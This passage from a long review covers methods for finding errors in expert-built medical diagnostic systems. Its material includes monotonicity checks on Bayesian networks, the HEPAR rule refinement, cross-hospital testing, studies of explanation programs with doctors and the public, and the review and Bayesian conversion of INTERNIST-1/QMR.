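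Working independently, both vets were confident that in all four pairs the pig with the extra sign was more likely to have swine fever. They said that an unsteady gait together with abnormal faeces points particularly to swine fever, and they could not think of another disease within the network's scope that would explain the combination better, so the network was wrong about all four pairs. The errors are small, but they would be hard to find by reading through more than 2,400 probabilities, because each one might look reasonable on its own.

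This saves experts' time, since the vets made four comparisons and the program made 80. But it assumes that the other 76 expectations were right, and the vets did not check them. The vets also warned that diagnosis of infectious animal diseases is not monotone in general, and easily thought of exceptions. The test shows which combination of signs causes trouble, but not which probabilities or arrows to change.

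The number of comparisons also grows quickly. With n yes/no signs, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, which is 5,120 for ten signs and over ten million for twenty. One of the vets suggested a practical limit, saying that a pig with more than six abnormal signs would be dead. For larger networks, there is probably no fast method that always works. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2004; posted online in 2012) proves that checking monotonicity is coNP^PP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on some networks. The problem remains hard even for networks with at most one path between any two variables, where calculating a single diagnosis is usually easy.

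The same work offers a faster check. A program gives an arrow a plus sign if a higher value of the parent always makes higher values of the child more likely, whatever the values of the other parents. It gives a minus sign if a higher value of the parent always makes them less likely, and a question mark if the direction varies. In the fever network, pneumonia raises the probability of fever from 0.05 to 0.905 in patients without flu and from 0.81 to 0.981 in patients with it, so the arrow gets a plus. The program multiplies the signs along each path from a finding to the disease, so that two minuses make a plus, and then combines the paths, giving a question mark if one is positive and another negative.

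A plus for every finding proves that the network is monotone. If any finding gets a question mark, the network may or may not be monotone, because the program does not account for the size of the effects, and a strong positive path might outweigh a weak negative one.

The researchers tried this on a network for judging the stage of oesophageal cancer, which they had built with specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The network had given the correct stage for about 85% of 156 patients, but it went wrong for one type of patient. It has variables for 23 test results, of which 21 ought to be monotone. The program confirmed that 19 of them were and gave question marks for the other two. The researchers looked more closely, with help from the signs on the arrows, and found that those two were not monotone, which explained the errors they already knew about from the patients' records.

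Careful building does not prevent such errors. Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014), in *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, argue that builders should check for them before anyone uses a network. They propose an algorithm that may make a full check feasible for a range of real networks.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to its cause

When a system gives a bad answer on a test case, someone still has to find the fault. This is easier with a rule-based system, because it can list the rules it used for each patient. Between 1984 and 1990, the hepatologist Roelof Janssens and the computer scientist Peter Lucas built one called HEPAR, for about 80 disorders of the liver and bile ducts. It is unrelated to the Polish network HEPAR II.

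*Refinement of the HEPAR Expert System* (Lucas, 1994) reports that when the builders first ran HEPAR on real patients, in many cases it could not give acceptable advice. Many rules were so strict that they almost never applied to a patient who had the disease. One rule for primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic disease of the bile ducts, required the patient to be female. Most patients are, but men get it too, so the builders added a second rule for men with a lower certainty factor.

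Other rules were too loose. One diagnosed polycystic disease with complete certainty if a patient had abdominal pain, an enlarged liver and several cysts on ultrasound, and met some other conditions. It did not require the absence of fever, so it could also apply to patients with infected cysts. Lucas suggests that doctors learn the typical picture of a disease from textbooks and the usual circumstances from experience, and may not think to mention the exceptions or the circumstances. A second hepatologist who read these two rules would very likely have approved both.

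Lucas also counted how often the system used each rule for 82 patients from Leiden. It used only 180 of the roughly 500 rules, and 72 of those just once. The other 320 or so could have contained mistakes without affecting any of the results. Going through the reasoning for individual patients took so long that other hepatologists could take only a limited part.

In *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Oniśko, Lucas and Druzdzel (2001), among them builders of HEPAR and HEPAR II, found it particularly useful that testers can follow a rule-based system's reasoning from rule to rule. With a Bayesian network, they say, a builder learns how a change will affect the diagnoses mainly by running test cases. Contrary to the usual view, then, the rule-based system is more transparent, at least for finding the source of an error, because each rule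 corresponds directly to a step in the diagnosis, whereas many probability tables contribute to each of the network's answers.

The two kinds of system differ too much for one to be simply turned into the other. Korver and Lucas (1993), in *Converting a Rule-based Expert System into a Belief Network*, tried this with part of HEPAR and found that the rules did not contain much of the medical knowledge the network needed.

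Elvira, a public program for building and running Bayesian networks, offers a partial substitute for a list of rules by letting a user enter several cases and see the probabilities for all of them together. In the fever network, the cases might be a patient with no known findings, one with fever, and one with fever and flu. In *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, Luque and Díez list debugging among the main reasons an expert system should explain its reasoning.

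In *Use of Elvira's explanation facility for debugging probabilistic expert systems* (2006), Lacave, Oniśko and Díez applied Elvira to medical networks that experts had built. *Knowledge Acquisition in PROSTANET* (2003) reports that Elvira's explanations also helped the builders of a prostate cancer network define its structure while they were still working on it.

This kind of display can help find errors like the one in HEPAR II's table for bleeding. A hepatologist who entered a normal INR in one case and a "very low" one in another would see a higher probability of bleeding in the second and suspect a mistake. But they would have to think of comparing those two cases. The swine fever test removes that need by going through every combination of the chosen signs.

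### Patients from another hospital

Oniśko and colleagues also ran HEPAR and HEPAR II on the same patients, 699 from Warsaw and 181 from Rotterdam. They used only the 46 findings that both systems recognised and compared only the diagnosis of primary biliary cirrhosis. This version of HEPAR II took its probabilities from patient records, so the researchers could set its probabilities from one city's records and test it on patients from the other.

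| System | Source of its probabilities | Patients tested | Patients with the disease correctly diagnosed | Patients without it wrongly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based HEPAR | – | Warsaw | 174 of 280 | 15 of 419 |
| Rule-based HEPAR | – | Rotterdam | 11 of 15 | 1 of 166 |
| HEPAR II | Warsaw | Warsaw | 263 of 280 | 61 of 419 |
| HEPAR II | Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 12 of 15 | 1 of 166 |
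| HEPAR II | Rotterdam | Warsaw | 170 of 280 | 12 of 419 |
| HEPAR II | Warsaw | Rotterdam | 14 of 15 | 57 of 166 |

When its probabilities came from the same hospital, the network recognised more patients with the disease than the rules did. This was partly because the rules often led to no conclusion, as they did for 414 of the Warsaw patients.

In the last row, the network with probabilities from Warsaw wrongly diagnosed primary biliary cirrhosis in about a third of the Rotterdam patients who did not have it. With probabilities from Rotterdam, it had made that mistake only once. Oniśko and colleagues see signs that the network had learned peculiarities of the data. The disease rates probably also contributed, since 40% of the Warsaw patients had the disease but only 8% of the Rotterdam patients did. An expert could not have found this fault by reading the arrows, because they were the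 same with either set of probabilities.

A program can sometimes warn that an individual patient falls outside what a network was built for. Kim and Valtorta's *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* discusses a method that compares the network with a "straw model", in which the findings are independent. Suppose two findings each occur in 10% of patients. The straw model gives a 1% probability of seeing both. If the network gives only 0.1%, the findings fit together badly, perhaps because the patient has a disease that the network lacks, or because somebody mistyped a result. The patient may also have a rare disease that the network handles correctly, so a warning calls for a closer look. The method would be poor at detecting that a disease is five times as common in one hospital as in another, since each patient's findings might still fit together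 well.

### Testing the arrows against patient records

Patient records can also test a graph directly, whether or not the diagnoses look reasonable. If two variables are related in the records but independent according to the graph, the graph is wrong or the records are misleading.

The small fever network has no arrow between flu and pneumonia, so it implies that pneumonia is equally common in people with and without flu. In a sample of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have flu and 20 have pneumonia, about two should then have both. If 8% of flu patients really have pneumonia, about eight will have both. If the diseases were unrelated, eight or more patients would have both in fewer than one in 2,000 such samples, so the records would be strong evidence of a missing arrow. A doctor could then say that flu can lead to pneumonia. The records alone would not show this, because a third factor such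 as old age might make both diseases more likely.

The result depends on which patients are in the records. Suppose the same test used only patients who came to a clinic with a fever. Even with the real link between the diseases, about 9.5% of the feverish patients with flu would have pneumonia, compared with about 20% of those without flu. Flu would seem to protect people from pneumonia, because the fever of patients without flu must have some other cause. For the same reason, a graph that correctly omitted the arrow would appear to fail the test. This problem is common because hospital records nearly always come from people who had symptoms.

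Testing for independence can reveal missing arrows but not unnecessary ones. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so it would pass any such test. The test also cannot always show which way an arrow should point. For example, arrows from burglary to alarm to telephone call imply that the call is independent of the burglary once the owner knows about the alarm, and reversing both arrows implies the same thing.

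Large networks also need many tests. Pathfinder's 108 findings form 5,778 pairs. If 5,000 of those pairs were independent given the disease, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 250 of them. The tests would also need enough patients with each of the 63 diseases, some of which are rare. Records are therefore more useful for checking the few missing arrows an expert already doubts than for checking every one. During his eight hours of reading, Nathwani could have marked the independence claims he found hardest to judge, and the builders could have tested those first.

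### Which tests also work on neural networks

Some of these tests need only the model's answers. Nathwani needed only a list of findings and the probabilities of the diseases to rate a case, so he could have rated a neural network's diagnoses the same way. The swine fever comparison also uses only inputs and outputs. Running it on the small neural network for pneumonia would show that adding fever always raises the probability and that adding flu to fever lowers it from 0.27 to 0.024. A doctor who knew nothing about the hidden nodes could then judge whether that fall makes sense.

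But comparing combinations requires inputs that have names and values that have an order. A vet can say that a pig with fever is sicker than one without, but nobody can rank two values of a single X-ray pixel by severity. The method therefore suits a neural network that receives a list of signs and test results much better than one that receives an image.

| Test | What it requires | Usable on a neural network that predicts disease from named findings? |
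|---|---|---|
| Rating diagnoses for individual cases | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Comparing combinations of signs | Named inputs with an order, and outputs | Yes |
| Running patients from another hospital | Inputs and outputs, and confirmed diagnoses | Yes |
| Combining the signs of arrows | Arrows and probability tables | No |
| Testing independence in patient records | Arrows, and records of the variables | No |
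| Comparing findings with a straw model | Probabilities of the findings themselves | No, because it predicts only the disease |

Readable parts also help after a test has failed. Heckerman and Nathwani could find the specific probabilities that made the difference even in the four Pathfinder cases they could not explain, and a pathologist could have reconsidered those probabilities. An expert can't reconsider a neural network's weights in the same way, so its builder would usually have to change the training. There are established ways to do this for monotonicity. Van der Gaag and colleagues cite a 1993 method for imposing it on neural networks, but for Bayesian networks they were still developing a way to learn probabilities that guarantee it.

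## Whether people can follow a Bayesian network's reasoning

When a network gives a surprising diagnosis, a doctor has to decide whether the network or their own judgement is wrong. Reading the probability tables rarely settles this, so the doctor needs to follow how the patient's findings led to the diagnosis.

### Why a correct answer can be surprising

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (posted online in 2013), Henrion and Druzdzel give a longer version of the example of the sneezing person and the cat. Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, perhaps from a cold or a cat allergy. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, then hears a small dog barking next door. Their network gives Harry's chance of having a cold as follows.

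| What Harry knows | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.08 |
| He is sneezing | 0.52 |
| He is sneezing, and there are paw prints | 0.27 |
| He is sneezing, there are paw prints, and a dog is barking | 0.45 |

The paw prints suggest a cat, so an allergy becomes a more likely explanation and a cold a less likely one. The barking then suggests a dog, which could also have made the paw prints, so they are weaker evidence of a cat and a cold becomes more likely again. The barking affects the probability of a cold only through five other variables. If Harry had heard the dog but seen no paw prints, the barking would not have changed that probability. How much a finding matters depends on the other findings, so a doctor cannot learn its importance once and apply it to every patient.

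One finding can also affect the probability of a disease through several paths that work in opposite directions. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented skin condition for which using a certain sunscreen is slightly protective. But people who use the sunscreen have probably been to a particular beach, and going there makes the condition much more likely. Learning that someone used the sunscreen lowers the probability of the condition by 4 percentage points along the direct path and raises it by 32 through the beach. The probability therefore rises by 28 points overall, though someone who looked only at the direct arrow would expect it to fall.

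*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) lists several reasons why a network's answer might surprise a user. There may be too many findings to combine in one's head, the findings may conflict, or the user may not understand how a finding leads to the diagnosis. The user may also disagree with the network's builders about medicine. A reviewer is looking for these disagreements, but they feel the same as the other surprises until someone works out the cause.

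### How people read causal graphs

Henrion and Druzdzel recorded people thinking aloud about problems like Harry's. Most had little trouble telling whether each new fact made a cold more or less likely. They said that a cold was about as likely as not after the sneezing, less likely after the paw prints, and more likely again after the barking. So people can reason about competing causes, at least in a familiar story that unfolds one step at a time.

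However, they used almost no numbers. Some traced the effect of each new fact from one event to the next. More often, they made up one or two complete stories and judged which was more believable. In one such story, Harry has a cold, there is no cat and the dog left the prints. This method gives a good approximation if the stories include the most probable ones, but Henrion and Druzdzel warn that overlooking a likely story can lead to severe bias. A doctor who forgets a possible disease would be making that mistake.

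Reading an unfamiliar graph seems to be harder. Ehud Reiter, who called Bayesian networks transparent but not intuitive, later helped test how well the public understands them. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, gave 124 people a short illustrated lesson and then a quiz. Of the 121 whose answers they report, only 79 (65%) could pick out an example of a variable, while 22 chose a probability and 16 chose an arrow. When asked about a graph of lung cancer, 102 correctly said that smoking causes the cancer, but 10 said that breathlessness does, and 7 said that the cancer causes smoking. Another 15 thought that an abnormal X-ray could not change any other probability because no arrows lead out of it. Anyone who believes this cannot make sense of a diagnostic network, which works backwards from findings to diseases.

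Doctors would presumably not make the medical mistakes, but they may also find it harder to reason from effect to cause than from cause to effect. Henrion and Druzdzel cite earlier research showing that people have this difficulty, and they noticed it in their own recordings.

Nyberg and colleagues say that users often have trouble with the rules that determine which findings can affect which variables (citing Rehder, 2025). They also cite Pilditch and colleagues (2025) for evidence that even experts cannot predict how a finding's effect will carry along a long path, or which of several paths is strongest. If so, a specialist who has approved every arrow and table may still be unable to predict the network's answer without running it.

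### What explanation programs display

Programs that explain a network's answers are almost as old as the networks. NESTOR, which Gregory Cooper built in 1984, could describe in English the causal links between a patient's findings and a diagnosis. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) distinguishes programs that explain the model, by displaying its variables, arrows and probabilities, from programs that explain the reasoning in a particular case. Most programs of the second kind show which findings counted for or against the diagnosis, and sometimes the paths through the network by which they did so.

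Programs explain a Bayesian network's reasoning in different ways. Pathfinder draws bars to show how strongly each possible value of a finding would favour one disease over another. INSITE, which Suermondt developed, highlights the paths that support the network's conclusion and shades those that conflict with it. BANTER, a program for training and decision support, describes the strongest and shortest paths in words.

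A more recent method lets doctors choose how much detail to read. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in badly injured patients. For one patient, the first level of the explanation lists the findings that raise the risk, such as blood in the chest and a low score for consciousness, and those that lower it, such as no broken long bones. The next level shows how the findings changed the network's estimates of variables that nobody observed directly, such as the overall severity of the injuries. The last level shows how each finding affected each of those estimates.

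All these programs have to measure how much a finding mattered, and they can reasonably do so in more than one way. BANTER considers each finding on its own. INSITE and the program by Kyrimi and colleagues remove one finding at a time and keep the rest. The small fever network shows how much the choice of method can matter for a patient with fever and flu.

| Finding | Effect as the only finding | Effect of removing it and keeping the other |
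|---|---|---|
| Fever | Pneumonia rises from 0.02 to 0.13 | Pneumonia falls from 0.024 to 0.02 |
| Flu | Pneumonia stays at 0.02 | Pneumonia rises from 0.024 to 0.13 |

In the middle column, the fever appears to matter and the flu appears irrelevant. In the right-hand column, the flu appears to matter a great deal and the fever hardly at all. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a doctor who saw only one would be misled about the case.

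Removing findings one at a time can also hide important ones. If either of two findings is enough to establish a diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, so the program may leave both out of its explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk because checking every combination of findings would take too long in an emergency department.

Other programs imitate the way people compare stories. *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) gives the example of a patient with high blood sugar. The network's most probable complete story is that the patient has recently eaten, does not have diabetes and has healthy insulin-producing cells. If a doctor objects that the patient probably does have diabetes, the program builds a new story from that point, in which the cells are working badly. A specialist can therefore challenge the network's reasoning one step at a time.

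But an explanation that is easier to follow than the network's calculation may differ from it. In a related method, Butz scores a chain of reasoning by multiplying the strengths of its steps, and notes that this does not follow the usual rules of probability. A doctor could agree with every step of such a chain without having checked the probability the network reports.

Replacing numbers with words causes similar trouble. A program by Henrion and Druzdzel describes a probability of 0.08 as "very unlikely", but they point out that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon". Their program can print the number beside the phrase.

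In 2002 Lacave and Díez concluded that no method of explaining Bayesian networks or rule-based systems was satisfactory for end users. They thought Bayesian networks needed explanation more, because people find probabilistic reasoning more foreign than rules that imitate a human expert.

### Studies with doctors and medical students

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on ALARM, a network of 37 variables that helps anaesthetists interpret monitor readings during surgery. They gave ten written cases to six residents and seven fourth-year medical students. For each case, the participants wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. Each participant had INSITE's explanations for half the cases and only ALARM's probabilities for the other half, which produced 65 assessments of each kind.

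| Change after consulting ALARM | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of the diagnosis list grew | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong share of the diagnosis list shrank | 13 | 16 |
| Participant added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Participant acted more confidently | 19 | 31 |
| Participant acted less confidently | 10 | 4 |
| Participant rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

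The differences in how often the wrong share grew (p = 0.01) and in new wrong diagnoses (p = 0.03) are unlikely to be due to chance. But the evidence is weaker than these p-values imply, because the tests treat the 130 assessments as independent when they came from only 13 people. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged participants' confidence from the actions they planned, and the difference in confidence was also significant. A simpler measure, based only on the type of action, showed no significant difference.

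To avoid misleading anyone, Suermondt and Cooper chose ten cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. Users were therefore always right to agree with the network, and explanations that only made its advice more persuasive would have improved diagnosis just as much. Suermondt and Cooper recognise this problem, and ask whether explaining a misleading answer would help users reject it or give them false confidence.

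The ratings of the model are more relevant to expert review. Participants tended to be more critical of ALARM when they had explanations, even though its answer was right, perhaps because they could see how many possibilities it left out. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the difference is real, explanations can help people see a network's limits even when they have no reason to doubt its answer.

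Kyrimi and colleagues used a similar design with 16 experienced clinicians and ten real trauma cases. They too chose only cases that the network had classified correctly. The clinicians saw the predicted risk of coagulopathy for every case and the explanation for half of them.

The explanations did not increase trust in the prediction (p = 0.82), and the clinicians planned the same actions with or without the computer's help. Clinicians who received explanations gave higher risk estimates for patients who had the condition (p = 0.048), but not lower estimates for patients who didn't. The researchers suggest that emergency doctors take much the same first steps whatever the predicted risk, and that the predictions seldom surprised such experienced clinicians.

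In 71% of the clinicians' initial assessments, at least half of the findings they considered important also appeared in the program's explanation. This figure may overstate agreement because the measure ignored any extra findings in the explanation, so a program that listed every finding would have scored 100%.

The clinicians' comments are more informative. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level and only "partially supporting" at the last. Another noticed that a lactate level of 4.5 counted against coagulopathy and wondered whether 4.6 would count in favour. These are good questions for a reviewer to ask, because the cause might be a quirk of the explanation or a mistake in the network. One clinician found the prediction reassuring when it agreed with their own, which suggests less critical use of the program.

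### Studies with other users

Most other studies asked people whether they felt they understood an explanation. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a murder case and four kinds of explanation. The method by Kyrimi and colleagues, which has levels of detail, did worst, and 13 people could not draw any conclusion from it. Competing stories did best, and 12 people reached a conclusion from them without doubts. This fits what Henrion and Druzdzel heard when people thought aloud. However, the murder network came from the inventors of the story method, which probably gave that method an advantage.

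The study recorded whether people thought they could reach a conclusion, but not whether the conclusion was right. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), the journal version, also concerns perceived understanding. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) likewise reports the preferences of 25 computing and engineering specialists who compared three ways of explaining the same answers.

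Babakov and colleagues used the factor-argument method from that work, which describes in words each path from the findings to the answer. After a quiz, participants saw a network's prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers excluded people who had rushed or done badly in the quiz. Most of the remaining 88 agreed that the explanation was clear and increased their trust. These ratings are weak evidence of whether people understood the network's reasoning, because there was no comparison group, everyone saw the explanation second, and nobody had to use it to answer a question.

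Some comments were more pointed than the ratings. Participants asked where the network's starting probabilities came from, and why it considered "no damage" the most likely result when some minor damage seemed almost inevitable. They had no training in insurance, but they had picked out a number that deserved checking. The program had displayed that number before giving any explanation, so they could question it without following the reasoning.

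Nyberg and colleagues tested what people could work out from a Bayesian network. They recruited 124 members of the public, nearly half of whom had no experience of such networks, and everyone had to pass a tutorial. The participants then answered questions about two small networks, one of them about sunscreen, which were invented so that general knowledge would not help. One group saw only the graph with its current probabilities. The other groups also had explanations in words, in colours and animations, or in both.

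Explanations raised the average mark per question by 0.21 to 0.51 on three types of question, where a correct response earned 1. These questions asked how much a finding changed the answer, how findings altered each other's effect, and how much each path contributed. Explanations with both words and pictures worked better than words alone for questions about paths, and better than pictures alone for questions about the effect of a finding.

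The explanations made no detectable difference on another type of question. Participants had to work out what would happen if they learned something new, for example that a person had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. The ice cream makes a visit to the beach more likely, and the visit affects the skin condition, but no explanation mentioned this. The researchers think their participants had too little training for such questions.

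The difference matters because the explanations largely stated the answers to the other questions. If the text said that a finding "greatly increases" the probability, a participant could choose the same phrase from a list. Finding and understanding that sentence is useful, but a reviewer also has to predict how the network should respond to cases that nobody has explained. The participants could not add findings or look at the probability tables, as a reviewer normally could. Practice with either might have helped them.

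### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

None of these studies tested whether people would find a mistake deliberately put into a network. The closest is *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), in which ten hospital clinicians judged predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be admitted. Each clinician judged ten cases, knowing that some of the predictions would be wrong, and five of the ten were.

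Every case came with three explanations. One was from a Bayesian network, and the other two described a separate machine-learning model. Of those two, one scored how far each input had pushed the prediction up or down (a method called SHAP), and the other was a small decision tree.

On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

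Some features of the study may have made the clinicians look less careful than they were. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably debatable. The correct predictions also came first, which may have encouraged the clinicians to trust the later ones. Nobody judged the cases without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved or worsened the clinicians' judgments. The clinicians also saw all three explanations together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the Bayesian network. Still, they usually accepted the wrong predictions despite having three explanations for each.

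The doctors also disliked the Bayesian network's explanations. *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (Orłowska, 2024), a master's thesis on the same study, reports that they found the network incomprehensible, unhelpful and too demanding. They preferred SHAP, which reduces a prediction to a list of contributions that are added together. These doctors found the Bayesian network, which was supposed to need no extra explanation, harder to follow than a SHAP summary of a model they could not read.

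A clear, accurate explanation may not reveal a structural error. The small fever network wrongly lacks an arrow from flu to pneumonia, so its probability of pneumonia falls too far, to 0.024, when a feverish patient is found to have flu. If the network had the arrow and 8% of flu patients had pneumonia, the probability would fall only from about 0.14 to 0.095. An explanation program could accurately report for either network that flu accounts for the fever and so makes pneumonia less likely.

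A doctor would probably find that explanation convincing, because the direction is right and the reasoning is familiar. The mistake is in how far the probability falls, and the people Henrion and Druzdzel recorded hardly thought about the size of such changes. A program that displays the network's paths also cannot show one that the network lacks, so the doctor would have to remember without help that flu can lead to pneumonia. Printing 0.024 beside the explanation would at least let the doctor question the number.

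## How expert-built diagnostic systems performed in use

A few expert-built systems moved beyond laboratory tests and were used in hospital wards, on doctors' computers or by the public, where new patients could reveal mistakes that reviewers had missed. Nobody seems to have compared the same system released with and without expert review, so the evidence on whether review prevents errors is indirect. The systems also used different methods, and only some were Bayesian networks.

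| System | How it ranks diseases or treatments | Where its content came from |
|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 and its successor QMR | Points for and against each disease | Doctors, working from published research |
| QMR-DT | Bayesian network with noisy-OR | INTERNIST-1's content, plus disease rates from hospital statistics |
| DXplain | Points for and against each disease | Doctors, working largely from published research |
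| TREAT | Bayesian network | Research, hospital data and experts |
| Infermedica | Bayesian network with noisy-OR | Doctors, working mainly from published research |
| Babylon | Bayesian network | Disease rates from health statistics, other probabilities from doctors |

### How doctors reviewed INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, was an attempt to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a system with over 500 disease profiles. Each profile lists the findings that patients with the disease can have. For each finding, one number shows how strongly it suggests the disease, and another shows how often patients with the disease have it. A third number, which is the same for every disease, shows how much the finding needs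 explaining.

The program turned these numbers into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice adds 4 points, and a certain pattern of white cells in a liver biopsy adds 20. Fever is common in alcoholic hepatitis but also in many other illnesses, so it adds only 1 point if present and subtracts 15 if absent. A patient with jaundice and the biopsy finding but no fever scores 9. If the patient also has a finding of medium importance that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain, the score drops to −1.

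A liver specialist can check the claim that most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but no fact about the liver shows whether the absence of fever should lower the diagnosis's score by 15 points or 12. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) call the scoring "quasi-probabilistic" in the first part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*.

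The profiles went through an unusually thorough review. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, says that a student or doctor typically spent two to four weeks on each profile, reading 50 to 250 articles. The student or doctor could list a finding only if at least two separate groups had reported it in their own patients. They took any inconsistencies to specialists, and then the project's doctors reviewed the profile in a seminar led by Jack Myers, the project's senior physician.

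The doctors also compared each new profile with those of similar diseases. For example, if the profile for widespread tuberculosis included urinary and genital findings but a new profile for a widespread fungal infection did not, someone went back to the library to find out why. In much the same way, paired comparisons helped Nathwani remember findings he had left out of Pathfinder.

In 1982 Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases. It did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but less well than the experts who had discussed the cases, and its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Some of its faults came from limits on what a disease profile could record, so checking the existing entries more carefully would not have fixed them. For example, INTERNIST-1 could record abdominal pain as acute or chronic, but not that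 the pain had started near the navel and moved to the lower right within hours, as it often does in appendicitis.

The team also kept looking for faults after the seminars. They tested each new profile on an obvious textbook case, then on harder published and local ones, and tried about 2,000 cases in all over two decades. Whenever the system missed a diagnosis that a biopsy, autopsy or similar evidence had confirmed, Myers or a colleague looked for gaps in the profiles. Every two or three years, the team reran all the textbook cases to check whether later changes had spoiled an answer.

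The project team changed a profile only if published research supported the change, so they could not just adjust numbers until a test case came out right. This made it less likely that fixing one case would worsen the results on others. The team relied on running cases as well as on review, but without a count of the gaps these cases exposed, it is hard to say how much the team had missed in the seminars.

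### Agreement between reviewers, and later changes

In *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* (1993), Nunzia Giuse and colleagues tested whether different doctors would build the same profile of a disease. Seven internists independently profiled an abscess beside the kidney, using the same 109 articles. All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. They were most likely to agree on findings that most patients with the disease have.

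This agreement is encouraging compared with that of the swine fever experts, whose probabilities covered most of the scale. But choosing findings from a supplied set of articles is easier than estimating probabilities from memory. The physicians' choice of supporting articles was related to how closely they agreed with the majority, so some of the disagreement probably came from what they read. Agreement on one disease does not show that the articles were right, or that doctors would agree as well on other diseases.

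In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) studied how QMR profiles become outdated. Five physicians who were not among the original developers updated 15 profiles, and a review group decided on the final versions. The updates changed 16% of entries overall and up to 95% in a single profile. The physicians most often revised the recorded frequency of a finding or added a new finding.

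The main reason for the changes was new medical evidence, so most of them do not suggest mistakes by the original reviewers. However, some articles the physicians cited dated back as far as 1944, so the original reviewers may have overlooked some of the evidence. Laboratory findings changed much more than symptoms or physical examination findings, which is another reason to begin with the laboratory tables when reviewing a network.

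### What changed when QMR became a Bayesian network

Researchers turned this carefully reviewed content into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. It has a simple structure, with arrows only from diseases to findings and a noisy-OR for every finding. In the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared it with QMR on 23 single-disease cases from a medical education service. They also tested a version that gave all diseases the same rate, and another that gave all findings the same very low background rate.

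| Correct disease ranked | QMR | QMR-DT | QMR-DT, equal disease rates | QMR-DT, equal background rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| In the top five | 21 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 16 |

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network, which makes its assumptions easier to see, but its accuracy did not differ significantly from QMR's. The comparison put QMR at a disadvantage, because it was run only once on each case and its builders meant doctors to use it interactively.

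Only the change to the background rates made QMR-DT significantly worse. A background rate is the probability that a finding appears without any of the network's diseases causing it. The researchers set these rates to 1 in 100,000, compared with an average of about 1 in 550 in the original network. With rates that low, the network has to attribute almost every finding, even an incidental one, to some disease. For one patient with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, the original network ranked that disease first and the altered network ranked it 352nd.

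These background rates are hard for an expert to review. A rheumatologist can estimate how many patients with giant cell arteritis have headaches, but the background rate depends on every cause of headache that the network leaves out.

The cases also revealed a mistake in QMR-DT. One man had primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and the system gave it a probability of exactly zero. To get the rate for men, QMR-DT subtracted the number of women discharged from hospital with the disease from the total number of patients discharged with it. The published statistics gave 3,000 for both, probably because of rounding or small samples, so the rate for men came out as zero. Middleton and colleagues noticed the error only when they ran the case. They then assumed 1,000 men and ran it again.

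An endocrinologist who saw "men: 0" beside the disease would almost certainly have objected. The medical content had been through years of review, but this number came from a later calculation. Searching for zeros after the conversion could have found it without any test patients.

Omissions were a bigger problem. Of the 62 cases the education service supplied, 15 had a diagnosis that was not in QMR, and another six had a main diagnosis missing from the older INTERNIST-1 content used for QMR-DT. Middleton and colleagues reasonably excluded these 21 cases because they were comparing two ways of calculating. But a doctor using QMR-DT for one of these patients would have received a list of diagnoses that could not include the right one.

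### Whether the programs helped doctors

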